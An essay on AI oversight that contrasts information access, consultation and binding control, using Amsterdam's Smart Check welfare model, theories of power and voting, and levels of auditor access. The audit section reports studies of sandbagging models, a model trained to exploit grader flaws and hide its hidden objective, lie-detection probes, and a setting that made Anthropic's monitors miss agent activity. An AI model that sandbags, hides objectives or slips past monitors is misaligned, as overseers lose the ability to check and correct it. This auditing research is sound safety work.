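# When Transparency and Access to AI Systems Fall Short of Oversight Power

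## What information, consultation and binding control mean

Outside oversight of artificial intelligence lets people who neither build nor run an AI system learn about it, comment on it or change it. Public registers, audits, advisory panels, regulators and courts are all forms of outside oversight, but they differ greatly in what they let an outsider do. An outsider may read a full description of a system but have no say in whether it runs, or may give advice that the people in charge are free to ignore. Scholars of city planning and public administration have studied these differences since the 1960s, and research on AI oversight takes much of its vocabulary from their work.

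### A fraud-scoring model in Amsterdam

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as assets and number of registered addresses. Investigators could demand bank records from applicants with high scores or visit them unannounced, and payments could stall in the meantime. More than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing, and the city hoped the model would flag fewer people.

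Claimants could read about Smart Check from spring 2023, when the city listed it on the Algorithm Register, a government website for algorithms in public use. On the register's *Researchworthiness* page, anyone could see what data the model used and that an employee reviewed each flag before an investigation began. The page gives a contact address but no procedure for objecting. The city last edited it in September 2025, two years after the pilot ended. It now marks the model as out of use but still includes the claim, written before the pilot's results came in, that the model selects applications better than staff do.

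From late 2021, the city also sought claimants' views by presenting the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. The members disliked the plan from the start. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued", adding that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the experiment, though by its own account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council did get potentially discriminatory variables, including age, removed from the model.

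Claimants' representatives could not stop the project. If a city rule, enforceable in court, had required the Participation Council's consent for any pilot, the letter of March 2022 would have ended it. Instead, the team tested the model that May, found that it wrongly flagged migrants and men too often, corrected for this, and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it in 2023. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model was biased again in the pilot, this time against women and Dutch nationals. The city calls its bias analysis inconclusive. It also says the model seemed to outperform the old method, which the journalists dispute. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council endorsed his decision the following April.

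The register page provides *information access*, the ability to see facts about an AI system or the organisation behind it, with no say over what happens next. The Participation Council had *consultation*, in which a decision-maker asks for views and may accept or reject them. The imagined consent rule would have given the council *binding control*, the authority to require, block or reverse a decision about a system, with some means of enforcing it. Such a rule creates a *decision right*, a formal entitlement to take part in a decision through a vote, veto or right of consent. Enforcement usually depends on a *sanction*, a penalty for failing to comply, such as a fine, a court order or a strike.

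Dutch campaigners did win a binding decision against another welfare-fraud system. Vervloesem's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) describes how the national government ran SyRI, which matched citizens' personal data across databases, despite major objections from the Dutch Data Protection Authority and the Council of State. Civil rights activists then sued. The court held that SyRI breached the European human rights treaty and privacy law, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The ruling stopped the system, which the two official bodies' objections had not done.

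Amsterdam both built Smart Check and used it, which made the city its *developer* and its *deployer*. These roles are often separate, as when a public agency buys software from a company. An *evaluator* is an outside party that tests a model or examines a developer's practices. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports acted as an evaluator when it reran the bias analysis and found that Smart Check was also more likely to wrongly flag parents, which the city had not checked for. An *auditor* is an evaluator that checks against a stated standard, and a *regulator* is a public authority that supervises compliance with the law.

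A *stakeholder* is anyone with an interest in how a system behaves, so the group can be very large. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, draw attention to people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with one, such as those whose online posts become training data.

An official title is a poor guide to authority. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the pilot only in the month set for its launch. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" and had not been asked to vote. The council later endorsed the decision to stop the pilot.

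### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known ranking of such arrangements comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) examined federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, mainly Model Cities, which channelled renewal money through city governments that were supposed to involve residents. She defined citizen participation as citizen power and ranked it on eight rungs by how much citizens could determine the end product.

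She called the bottom two rungs nonparticipation. In *manipulation*, officials put residents on rubber-stamp committees to win their support. In *therapy*, they treat residents as the problem to be cured. Her example of therapy is a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor told him to take the baby home and feed it sugar water. When he complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to child-care classes.

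*Informing* is the third rung of Arnstein's ladder and *consultation* the fourth. Arnstein argues that informing goes wrong when information flows only from officials to citizens and comes late in the planning. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, Black residents noticed that four of six proposed playgrounds would go to the white half of the neighbourhood. An official responded with a long technical explanation of land costs that most residents could not follow, and the residents endorsed the plan. Consultation at least lets people respond, through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and public hearings. On the fifth rung, *placation*, a few citizens get seats on a board or a standing right to advise, but officials keep the right to judge the advice. The Participation Council in Amsterdam fits on this rung.

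Arnstein grouped these three rungs as tokenism. People on them may hear and be heard, but they lack the "muscle", in her word, to make the powerful act on what they say. This wastes participants' time and also does harm by giving officials evidence that they involved the public. She did not think informing or consulting worthless, but she objected to programmes that stop there. She called informing potentially the most important first step, and she described planners in Denver who had meant to offer consumer education to residents overcharged by local shops. After the residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed their cheques, the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead.

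Citizens gain decision-making power from the sixth rung up. In a *partnership*, they share decisions with officials under rules that neither side can change alone. Philadelphia residents held five of eleven seats on the policy committee, had more than $20,000 a month for their own organisation and staff, and could stop any plan from going to the city council until officials had resolved their disagreements with them. With *delegated power*, citizens hold the majority. A neighbourhood corporation in New Haven had eleven of twenty-one seats and $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant. With *citizen control*, the top rung, citizens run a programme outright. No Model City could reach this rung because city councils kept final approval by law.

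By Arnstein's count, only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared power to any significant degree, and all but one of those did so only because residents angrily demanded it.

AI researchers have adapted Arnstein's ladder. Ajmani and colleagues use three rungs, in which people first know enough to decide whether to take part, then can agree or refuse, and finally can shape the outcome of their participation. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to AI*, place the users of most AI systems at informing or consultation at best on Arnstein's scale, and adapt it into four tiers, the lowest for people who only consume AI services. They argue for a "power right" to shape what systems are for, distinct from narrower rights to an explanation or to contest a decision. A guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should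 follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, distinguishes "consultative engagement" from "governance authority" and criticizes policy frameworks for often conflating the two. A company that reports having engaged its stakeholders may have shared a decision with them or only sent them a questionnaire.

### Is higher always better?

Many people who work on participation dislike the ladder, with some reason. Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, objects that it combines a scale of how much influence people have with approval of their having more. He argues that a consultative role suits the public better than full control in some settings. Tritter and McCallum, in *The snakes and ladders of user involvement*, similarly think that an exclusive emphasis on power gets in the way of involving patients usefully in health services.

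Arnstein invited the criticism by calling consultation on its own a "sham", which is a judgment as well as a measurement. But her scale can be used without her judgments. Whether a group can block a decision is a question of fact, and one can answer it without believing that the group should have that power. Arnstein herself listed arguments against community control, including higher costs, fragmented services and opportunism by new leaders, and said that nobody should take them lightly.

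Claimants had no veto over Smart Check. Whether they should have had one is a separate question, and the answer depends on how one weighs the harms on each side and on who should do the weighing. A veto in 2022 would have kept some 1,600 applications out of a pilot that the city could not certify as free of discrimination. It would also have left the work with human caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, criticized the eventual decision to stop because it sent the city back to a process with its own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated but still did not want the pilot.

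Fung replaces the single ladder with three dimensions. The first is who takes part, which ranges from officials and paid representatives, through volunteers with a strong interest and randomly chosen citizens, to anyone who turns up. The second is how participants communicate and decide. They may only listen, state their preferences, or develop them through discussion, and in more demanding settings they bargain or deliberate towards a joint choice. The third is how much authority participants have. At the low end, they attend for their own education. Above that, they may sway public opinion, advise officials, govern jointly with them, or decide directly.

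These dimensions can vary separately, which is an advantage over the ladder. A randomly selected panel that studies a subject for weeks may be far more representative and better informed than an ordinary public hearing, yet have no more authority. Someone who judges a process by the quality of its discussion can easily miss this.

Fung expects advice to be enough when officials have simply misread what the public wants, because a well-run advisory forum can correct them without any formal power. When those in charge benefit from excluding others, he expects them to ignore advice. His main example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where from 1989 the city moved decisions about its capital budget from the city council to open neighbourhood assemblies. The share of neighbourhoods with running water rose from 75% to 98%, and sewer coverage rose from 45% to 98%. He credits the reform for these gains,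 though a before-and-after comparison of one city cannot rule out other causes.

### Accountability, oversight and control

Arnstein and Fung deal mainly with influence on a decision before it is made, while accountability concerns what happens afterwards. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as fines, vetoes or a ruined reputation. Bovens insists on this last element because the mere possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information.

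Under this definition, transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing a document does not oblige any particular body to examine it. Consultation is not accountability either, because it gathers views on a decision that has not yet been made and does not require anyone to justify or answer for anything. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only make recommendations may still get results if parliament is willing to press the agency.

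In Amsterdam the alderman answered to the city council. He said he had stopped the pilot because he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and because other parties would have been right to criticise him. He was anticipating a forum's judgement, and Bovens counts such anticipation among the ways accountability shapes later policy. The alderman did not answer to the Participation Council, which had raised the same worry about discrimination twenty months earlier.

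Bovens treats control as a wider idea than accountability. Control means "having power over" someone, and it includes orders and laws that direct conduct in advance without requiring anyone to explain themselves.

Writing about AI often uses "control" to mean something other than binding control. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed management and AI research and found that "oversight" and "control" are frequently conflated. They propose keeping "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs, such as a hard limit on what it may do, and "oversight" for policy, governance and any review after the fact. The two depend on each other. Testers who find a dangerous flaw before release have done oversight, but preventing the harm requires a control that someone can apply.

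Part of the confusion comes from where people draw the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector is a control if counted as part of the line but provides oversight if counted as separate, even though the job is the same. The phrase "human in the loop" adds to the confusion because it can describe a person with real discretion or one whose job is to tick a box.

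Manheim and Homewood use "control" to mean control over a machine, whereas binding control is authority over the organisation that runs the machine. The employees who reviewed Smart Check's flags could overrule the model on a single application, but this gave claimants no power over whether the city used it. A regulator's order to withdraw a system binds the deployer completely, yet Manheim and Homewood would class it as oversight because it works at the level of governance. The phrase "human oversight" in a law or a company's promise does not, on its own, specify whether anyone outside the organisation can make it stop using the system.

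## How to tell whether someone has power over an AI system

An outsider who asks for a change to an AI system and then sees it happen may not have caused it. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagined a man on a street corner who "commands" all passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A police officer who diverts the same traffic from its usual route does have power. Dahl concluded that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do.

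He measured this as the difference between two probabilities. If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes when the president appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance without the appeal, the president's power over that vote, by that means, is 0.3. He thought it was not very useful to say only that the president has power over Congress.

One test of whether a stakeholder has power over an AI system is whether the system would have behaved differently if the stakeholder had wanted something else and the developer's own wishes had stayed the same. Suppose a patients' group asks a company to stop its chatbot from recommending drug doses, and the company does so, but its lawyers had already insisted on the change. If the group had asked for more advice on doses instead, the chatbot would still have stopped giving it. The group therefore had no power over the result, even though it got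 what it asked for.

### Power and luck

The political theorist Brian Barry would have called the patients' group lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definitions of luck, "the probability of getting what you want without trying", and decisiveness, the amount by which trying raises that probability. Actors have more power the more opposition they can overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier but no more powerful.

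Barry's point about opposition matters when a developer is well disposed toward stakeholders. A chief executive might, for example, poll users every month and do whatever they prefer. These users pass the test above, because the system would have been different if they had wanted something else. But they would lose their influence if a new chief executive had no interest in polls. One therefore has to run the test a second time, with a developer who dislikes what the stakeholder wants.

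Keith Dowding (2003), in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, defends the idea that some groups are "systematically" lucky, meaning that they regularly get their way without acting because of how society is arranged. His best-known example is business owners, whom elected governments are reluctant to upset. Lukes and Haglund reply that owners constrain governments simply by running their businesses, and that chance alone cannot explain a decades-long match between one group's interests and political outcomes.

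The same problem arises with an AI company's customers. They are lucky if the company pleases them only because its tastes happen to match theirs, but they have some power as a group if it pleases them because they would otherwise cancel their subscriptions, even if none of them has ever threatened to leave. Dowding suggests telling the two apart by seeing what happens when someone challenges the group's interests, since people who are merely lucky have no means of responding.

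### A vote on releasing a model

A party's decisiveness in a formal vote can be calculated, usually with the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. This is the share of all possible combinations of votes in which the party could change the result by changing its own vote. *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) traces the measure to a 1946 paper by Lionel Penrose, which was largely forgotten until the lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented the idea in the 1960s. The measure assumes that each party is equally likely to vote yes or no and votes independently of the others.

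If five committee members decide by majority whether to release a model, one member's vote changes the result only when the other four split two to two. Those four can vote in 16 ways, 6 of which are even splits, so each member is decisive in 6/16 of cases, or 0.375. An adviser who addresses the committee but has no vote is never decisive.

If the adviser gains a veto, a release needs both a majority of members and the adviser's consent. The adviser is decisive whenever a majority wants to release, which is half the time. A member's vote now matters only if the other four split evenly and the adviser consents. This happens in 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.1875 of cases, so the veto halves each member's power.

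A milder reform would make the adviser an ordinary sixth member and require four votes for a release. Each person is then decisive when exactly three of the other five vote yes. That happens in 10 of 32 combinations, or 0.3125.

An adviser with no vote may still persuade members who have one. If one member adopts the adviser's view 20% of the time and otherwise votes independently, the adviser is decisive in 0.2 × 0.375 = 7.5% of cases, a fifth as often as an ordinary member. The adviser loses this power if that member stops listening.

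| Adviser's position | Adviser decisive | Each member decisive | Adviser gets the preferred outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote, no influence | 0 | 0.375 | 50% |
| No vote, sways one member 20% of the time | 0.075 | 0.375 (swayed member 0.3) | 54% |
| Sixth member, four votes needed | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 66% |
| Veto | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 75% |

The last column uses a formula by Penrose, in which a person's chance of ending up on the winning side is one half plus half of their decisiveness. An adviser with no influence still gets the preferred outcome half the time, by luck. If the adviser and the committee happened to agree on nine releases out of ten, the adviser would succeed 90% of the time, more often than the veto holder in the table, so a high success rate is poor evidence of power.

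The measure doesn't account for what the members want. If all five are eager to release every model, a veto could change every decision, but a sixth vote could change none. The measure also gives people no credit for causing a result together. When all three voters vote yes under majority rule, none of them is decisive, because the motion would still have passed 2–1 if any one of them had voted no. In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2021) object that all three plainly helped bring about the result, and their alternative measure gives each a score of two-thirds for that vote.

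The Penrose-Banzhaf measure handles vetoes particularly poorly. An adviser who could force a release alone but could not stop one would also score 0.5, although someone worried about dangerous models would much rather have the veto. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta (2022) proposed five conditions that a sensible measure should meet when someone can block a decision, and found that the Penrose-Banzhaf measure fails four of them.

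### Five questions to ask

The calculation also assumes that the committee's vote decides the outcome. In a real company, someone else may have written the proposal, customers may already be using the model, or the chief executive may be free to ignore the vote. Five questions reveal these limits on the committee's power.

1. *Which decisions does it reach?* A group may have the final say over a chatbot's tone and none over whether an agency uses it to assess benefit claims. Manheim and Homewood quote a definition of control from management research as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Many arrangements provide only one or two of these.
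2. *Does it come before the decision is fixed?* Dahl made it a condition of power that A's attempt precede B's response. He described a company whose officials promptly obey every policy the president announces, until an investigator finds that the head of sales had proposed each policy to the president beforehand.
3. *Who can start it?* If a panel meets only when the developer calls it, the developer can keep it away from any subject by not calling it.
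4. *What sanction backs it?* For Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the threat of a sanction is what distinguishes power from mere influence. The threat works only if the people under threat know what they have to do, regard the penalty as a loss, would lose more by defying the demand than by complying, and believe that the other side will act. A fine smaller than the profit from breaking the rule fails on the third of these conditions.
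5. *Who can revoke it?* A developer that can dissolve a panel or let its contract lapse can end the panel's power when the two disagree, which is when the panel needs it.

Information alone gives people little power over an AI system, even when it is useful to them. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* considers software that tells people who were refused a residence permit what they would have to change, such as having more money in the bank. An applicant who follows this advice may get the permit, but in Dahl's terms the applicant has done something different while the system's rules have stayed the same. Pamuk argues that such explanations can increase the state's power over people by making them arrange their lives around criteria they can neither examine nor challenge.

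### Evaluators and whistleblowers

An outside evaluator who may test a model and publish the results, but cannot delay its release, makes no decisions about the model. Publication may still lead the developer to change the model if the developer worries about how customers or regulators will react. If, to use invented figures, developers fix 30% of serious flaws without outside scrutiny and 50% when an evaluator is about to publish, then the evaluator's power over those repairs is 0.2 by Dahl's measure, which is the difference between the two rates.

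An evaluator who can influence a developer by publishing findings has power in Dahl's broad sense, but not binding control. Any sanction must come from the evaluator's readers, and a developer whose customers have no alternative has little to fear from them. The evaluator also needs access to the model and the freedom to publish. If the contract lets the developer withdraw either one, the developer can end the arrangement.

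A whistleblower can start the process without the company's permission. Once an employee has reported a concealed danger to a regulator, the company cannot withdraw the report, though it may be able to fire the employee. Much like an adviser who sways one vote, the whistleblower has power equal to the chance of persuading someone multiplied by what that person can do. If a regulator can halt a release and does so for one report in five, whistleblowing stops one in five of the reported releases that would otherwise have gone ahead. If the regulator can only send a letter, whistleblowing may achieve little even when every report persuades the regulator to act.

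Timing often limits what a whistleblower can do. Someone who learns of a decision from its consequences can help reverse it but is too late to prevent it.

### A veto that nobody uses

Suppose a safety board has had a veto over a company's model releases for several years. In that time, the company's managers have approved ten models and the board has blocked none. This record would fit both a critic's claim that the veto has no real effect and a reply from the company that its managers take great care not to approve models the board would block.

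In the voting model, a veto holder whose opinions were independent of the committee's would block half of what the committee approved, so the probability of ten approvals in a row without a veto would be 1 in 1,024. The board's opinions and the managers' are almost certainly not independent. Either the managers are adapting to the board, the board is adapting to the managers, or they want the same things. The veto is shaping what the company does only in the first case.

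The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of adaptation the "rule of anticipated reactions". Bachrach and Baratz use it to warn against inferring too much from agreement. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to accept may see all of them become law without having any power over Congress. An advisory panel can likewise have all its recommendations adopted by learning to recommend only what the developer was already prepared to do.

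Anticipation can also hide power. If managers shelve a model because they expect a veto, the board has changed the outcome without acting. Dahl's original measure misses this because it compares what happens when A acts with what happens when A does nothing, and the board did nothing. According to Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl revised his definition in 1976 to start from A's preferences, partly to account for Friedrich's rule. For the same reason, the test at the start of this section is based on what the stakeholder wanted, not what the stakeholder did. A silent board passes the test if stricter preferences on the board would have led to stricter releases. The president with the agreeable bills fails it, because wanting a different law would not have produced one.

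The question about sanctions therefore has to cover unspoken threats, and the answer depends on what the developer's managers expect. Drafts that they withdrew before a board meeting would be good evidence, as would an old dispute that the board won. But Bachrach and Baratz observe that people who repeatedly threaten sanctions and never impose them gradually stop being believed. If a board has warned of a veto before each of ten releases and then approved them all, further warnings may have very little effect.

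### A public vote on the company's options

Suppose a company lets its users vote on which of three personalities a chatbot will have, and commits by contract to adopt the winner. Because the vote comes before the decision and is legally binding, the users as a body have real power over which of the three is chosen. But many of them may care much more about whether the company stores their conversations, which it will do whichever personality wins.

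Bachrach and Baratz called this "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues. It can happen without a vote or even a refusal. They cite a study of a small American town, given the pseudonym Springdale, where school administrators kept quiet about serious grievances. The administrators knew that rural values dominated the town and that its leaders settled everything by unanimous vote. A researcher who counted wins and losses in town decisions would have found no sign of the conflict, because nobody raised the grievances.

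In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons finds a similar gap in AI governance. Apart from a few narrow bans in the EU's AI Act, most schemes for accountability and participation don't address whether AI should be used at all in a field such as child protection. People may then have a say in how a system scores families but no chance to argue against scoring them at all.

Baldwin seems right that agenda-setting does not refute Dahl's account of power, though it is sometimes presented as doing so. Bachrach and Baratz criticized one of six working measures in Dahl's study of New Haven, a count of who successfully proposed or vetoed policies. Dahl's underlying idea, that power means getting people to do what they otherwise would not, applies just as well to someone who keeps a proposal off the agenda.

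The five questions need to be read broadly, though. The decisions an arrangement covers must include which options are considered and whether to build the system at all. "Before the decision is fixed" has to mean before anyone has narrowed the options. In Amsterdam, officials presented Smart Check to the Participation Council about two years after design work began. The power to start a process is worth much more if it includes the power to add a subject. One practical check is to list the outcomes stakeholders most want, including having no system, and see whether the arrangement offers any way to achieve them.

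Lukes and Haglund argue that powerful actors help shape what other people believe their own interests are, partly through the media. So even on this reading, the test can't show why nobody had a different wish, though it can show whether the system would have responded to one.

### Keeping a record of influence

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a person had wanted something different, so in practice the evidence of their power is always indirect. Dahl faced this problem when he and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over foreign policy and taxation between 1946 and 1954. They needed to know each senator's position before each vote, but could get only the votes. A senator who always guessed the majority's view and voted with it would have come out at the top of their ranking while influencing nobody. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. A company's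 list of the public suggestions it has adopted has a similar flaw, because the company may have already intended to do everything on it.

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a better record, the Participation Ledger. This machine-readable file links each contribution, such as a workshop comment or a report of harm, to a specific change in an AI system and to a test run before and after that change. Developers can rerun the tests on later versions to check whether the change is still in place. The ledger also records who took part, on what terms and for what pay. Mushkani derived the design from the documents of four urban AI projects. In one, community organisations in Montreal helped produce more than 42,000 annotations of images of public spaces. The documents from the four projects described participation mostly in narrative form and seldom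 tied a contribution to a particular change.

The repeated tests would make it harder for a developer to grant a request and quietly undo it a year later. But a link between a contribution and a change does not show that the developer would have acted differently without the contribution. Dahl's man on the street corner, who commands cars to drive on the right when they already do, could accurately record that the drivers did as he commanded. To help show what it would have done without the contributions, a developer would have to record its plans before hearing from participants and keep a list of the requests it turned down.

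The proposal also includes "Capability Vouchers", which would let authorised community representatives restrict or pause particular functions of a system. These would be decision rights, which are stronger than anything a record can provide. So far the vouchers exist only as a specification, and they would apply only where an organisation has agreed to honour them, a setting Mushkani calls an adoption boundary. A city could write vouchers into a purchasing contract and enforce them against the vendor in court, while a company that adopted them as internal policy could drop them again.

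## What auditors can find at each level of access

Stakeholders who want to change an AI system first need to know what is wrong with it, and they often depend on auditors to find out. Some auditors can only type questions into a model and read its answers, while others can examine the numbers inside it or interview the people who built it. All of this is information access, because it lets auditors learn about the system but gives them no power to make decisions about it.

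The usual names for the levels come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguished *black-box* access to a model's inputs and outputs, *grey-box* access to some of its inner workings and *white-box* access to all of them. It added *outside-the-box* access, meaning documents, data and other information about how a developer built and uses the model. As far as the public knew, outside audits of leading models were then almost entirely black-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) found that evaluators often still had little more than black-box access.

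### Asking the model questions

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can ask the same question many times, posing as a conservative in half the conversations and a liberal in the rest. If the answers differ consistently, the auditor has shown that the model panders on this question. If they don't, the model may still pander in other conversations, and nobody can try them all. A model may also have a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

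A developer can make black-box tests more informative without giving the auditor access to the model's internals. It can switch off the filters, show the auditor the model's written reasoning (its *chain of thought*), or supply a version without safety training, which helps the auditor tell whether the model is unable to answer a dangerous question or merely refuses to.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access, because it lets them test the actual system. The same training data or design can produce many models that behave differently, so an auditor who sees only the data or design cannot tell how the finished model behaves. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Black-box access also protects trade secrets and lets auditors reuse a test when the developer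 changes the model's design. Cen and Alur accept, however, that some audits need more than black-box access.

### Probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and then picking one. Grey-box access may include these probabilities. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts. An auditor who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. But the auditor must already know the prompt and the answer, so this method can't reveal which other prompts are dangerous.

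Some developers also let auditors *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The UK government's AI Security Institute tried this in a contest between two of its teams, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests, a behaviour called *sandbagging*. The other team tried ten ways of identifying the sandbaggers. It had little success reading transcripts or prompting the models to confess.

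Fine-tuning on a single worked example from the test restored the sandbagging models' full performance every time. But it also improved the honest models, so improvement didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. Fine-tuning can therefore show whether a model is able to do a task it had been failing, but not whether it was failing on purpose.

### Weights and activations

A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. An auditor with white-box access can read and change both. The auditor can also calculate *gradients*, which show how small changes inside the model or to its input would affect the output. Gradients help the auditor search for prompts that break a safeguard. These prompts often look like gibberish, so a person would be unlikely to think of them.

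The auditor can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that makes predictions from the activations. For the chatbot that may pander, the auditor could train a probe to predict whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues argue that if the probe fails, this is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of harmless-looking conversations. But a large model's activations will probably encode what the user said, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that it affects the answers.

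Probes can also raise false alarms. They worked fairly well in the AI Security Institute's contest until the opposing team gave its models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

With white-box access, auditors can determine whether a probe can read a particular fact from a model's activations, but not why the developers built the model as they did. Those reasons matter because, as Cen and Alur note, much of US law considers intent when assigning blame.

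### Documents, data and staff

Cen and Alur give an example of what an auditor might learn from a developer's documents. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the ranking formula could have questioned the weighting much earlier. Documents can establish what a developer chose to do, but the auditor still has to test the finished system to learn how it behaves.

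Staff can explain how a model fits into the company's other systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw that the nonprofit evaluator METR found while working inside Anthropic. Changing one setting made the company's monitors likely to miss an AI agent's activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

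Access to training data helped auditors find a model's hidden objective in an experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model on invented documents about 52 flaws in the automated graders that developers use in training, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing any of this. The three with access to the model and its training data found the hidden objective, and the one with only black-box access did not.

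The comparison involved only four teams, so it is weak evidence about the levels of access in general. The training data also described the flaws plainly, which real training data might not do. The fastest team found those documents with a white-box tool, but a simpler text search could have found them too, so the result supports access to data more than access to weights. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since built a broader set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, that auditors can use to compare their methods.

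### Trading access for data and computing power

A developer that refuses to open up its model may still let an auditor ask it more questions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far access, data and computing power can replace one another. They trained probes to carry out three auditing tasks and varied the level of access, the amount of data from the audited model, and the size of the probe, which they used as the measure of computing power.

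For each combination of the three, they recorded the best score from any of their probe designs. They then drew *level curves*, which join combinations with equal scores, as a contour line on a map joins places of equal height. If a curve passes through both a point with little access and much data and a point with much access and little data, an auditor can trade access for data. The curves come from experiments, not a general formula, and a better probe might do more with the same resources.

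The first task was to estimate a *fairness gap*, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers. Deeper access reduced the probe's error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with reasonably large probes. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them needs little else.

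In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and the layer of activations nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retains details of the real input.

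The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The probes used the same kind of score and were trained on transcripts of replies already labelled as honest or false.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Outputs and one layer of activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, access to one layer of activations helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so most of the benefit required far less than full access. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Mistral's model was the only one for which more data could make up for the missing activations.

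The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more data often lowered the score on these unfamiliar lies. In training, the lying models had instructions to deceive, so the probes may partly have learned to detect traces of those instructions. The curves for each access level also use the best of 64 runs on the test data, which an auditor with one attempt would usually not match.

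These results suggest that a rule on auditing should specify the access, data and computing power required for each purpose. A company could reasonably offer more queries instead of activations for a fairness audit, but not for a check on whether it is reporting its model's real responses.

Auditors also need time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can usually run existing tests but not design new ones.

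### Why testing the final version is not enough

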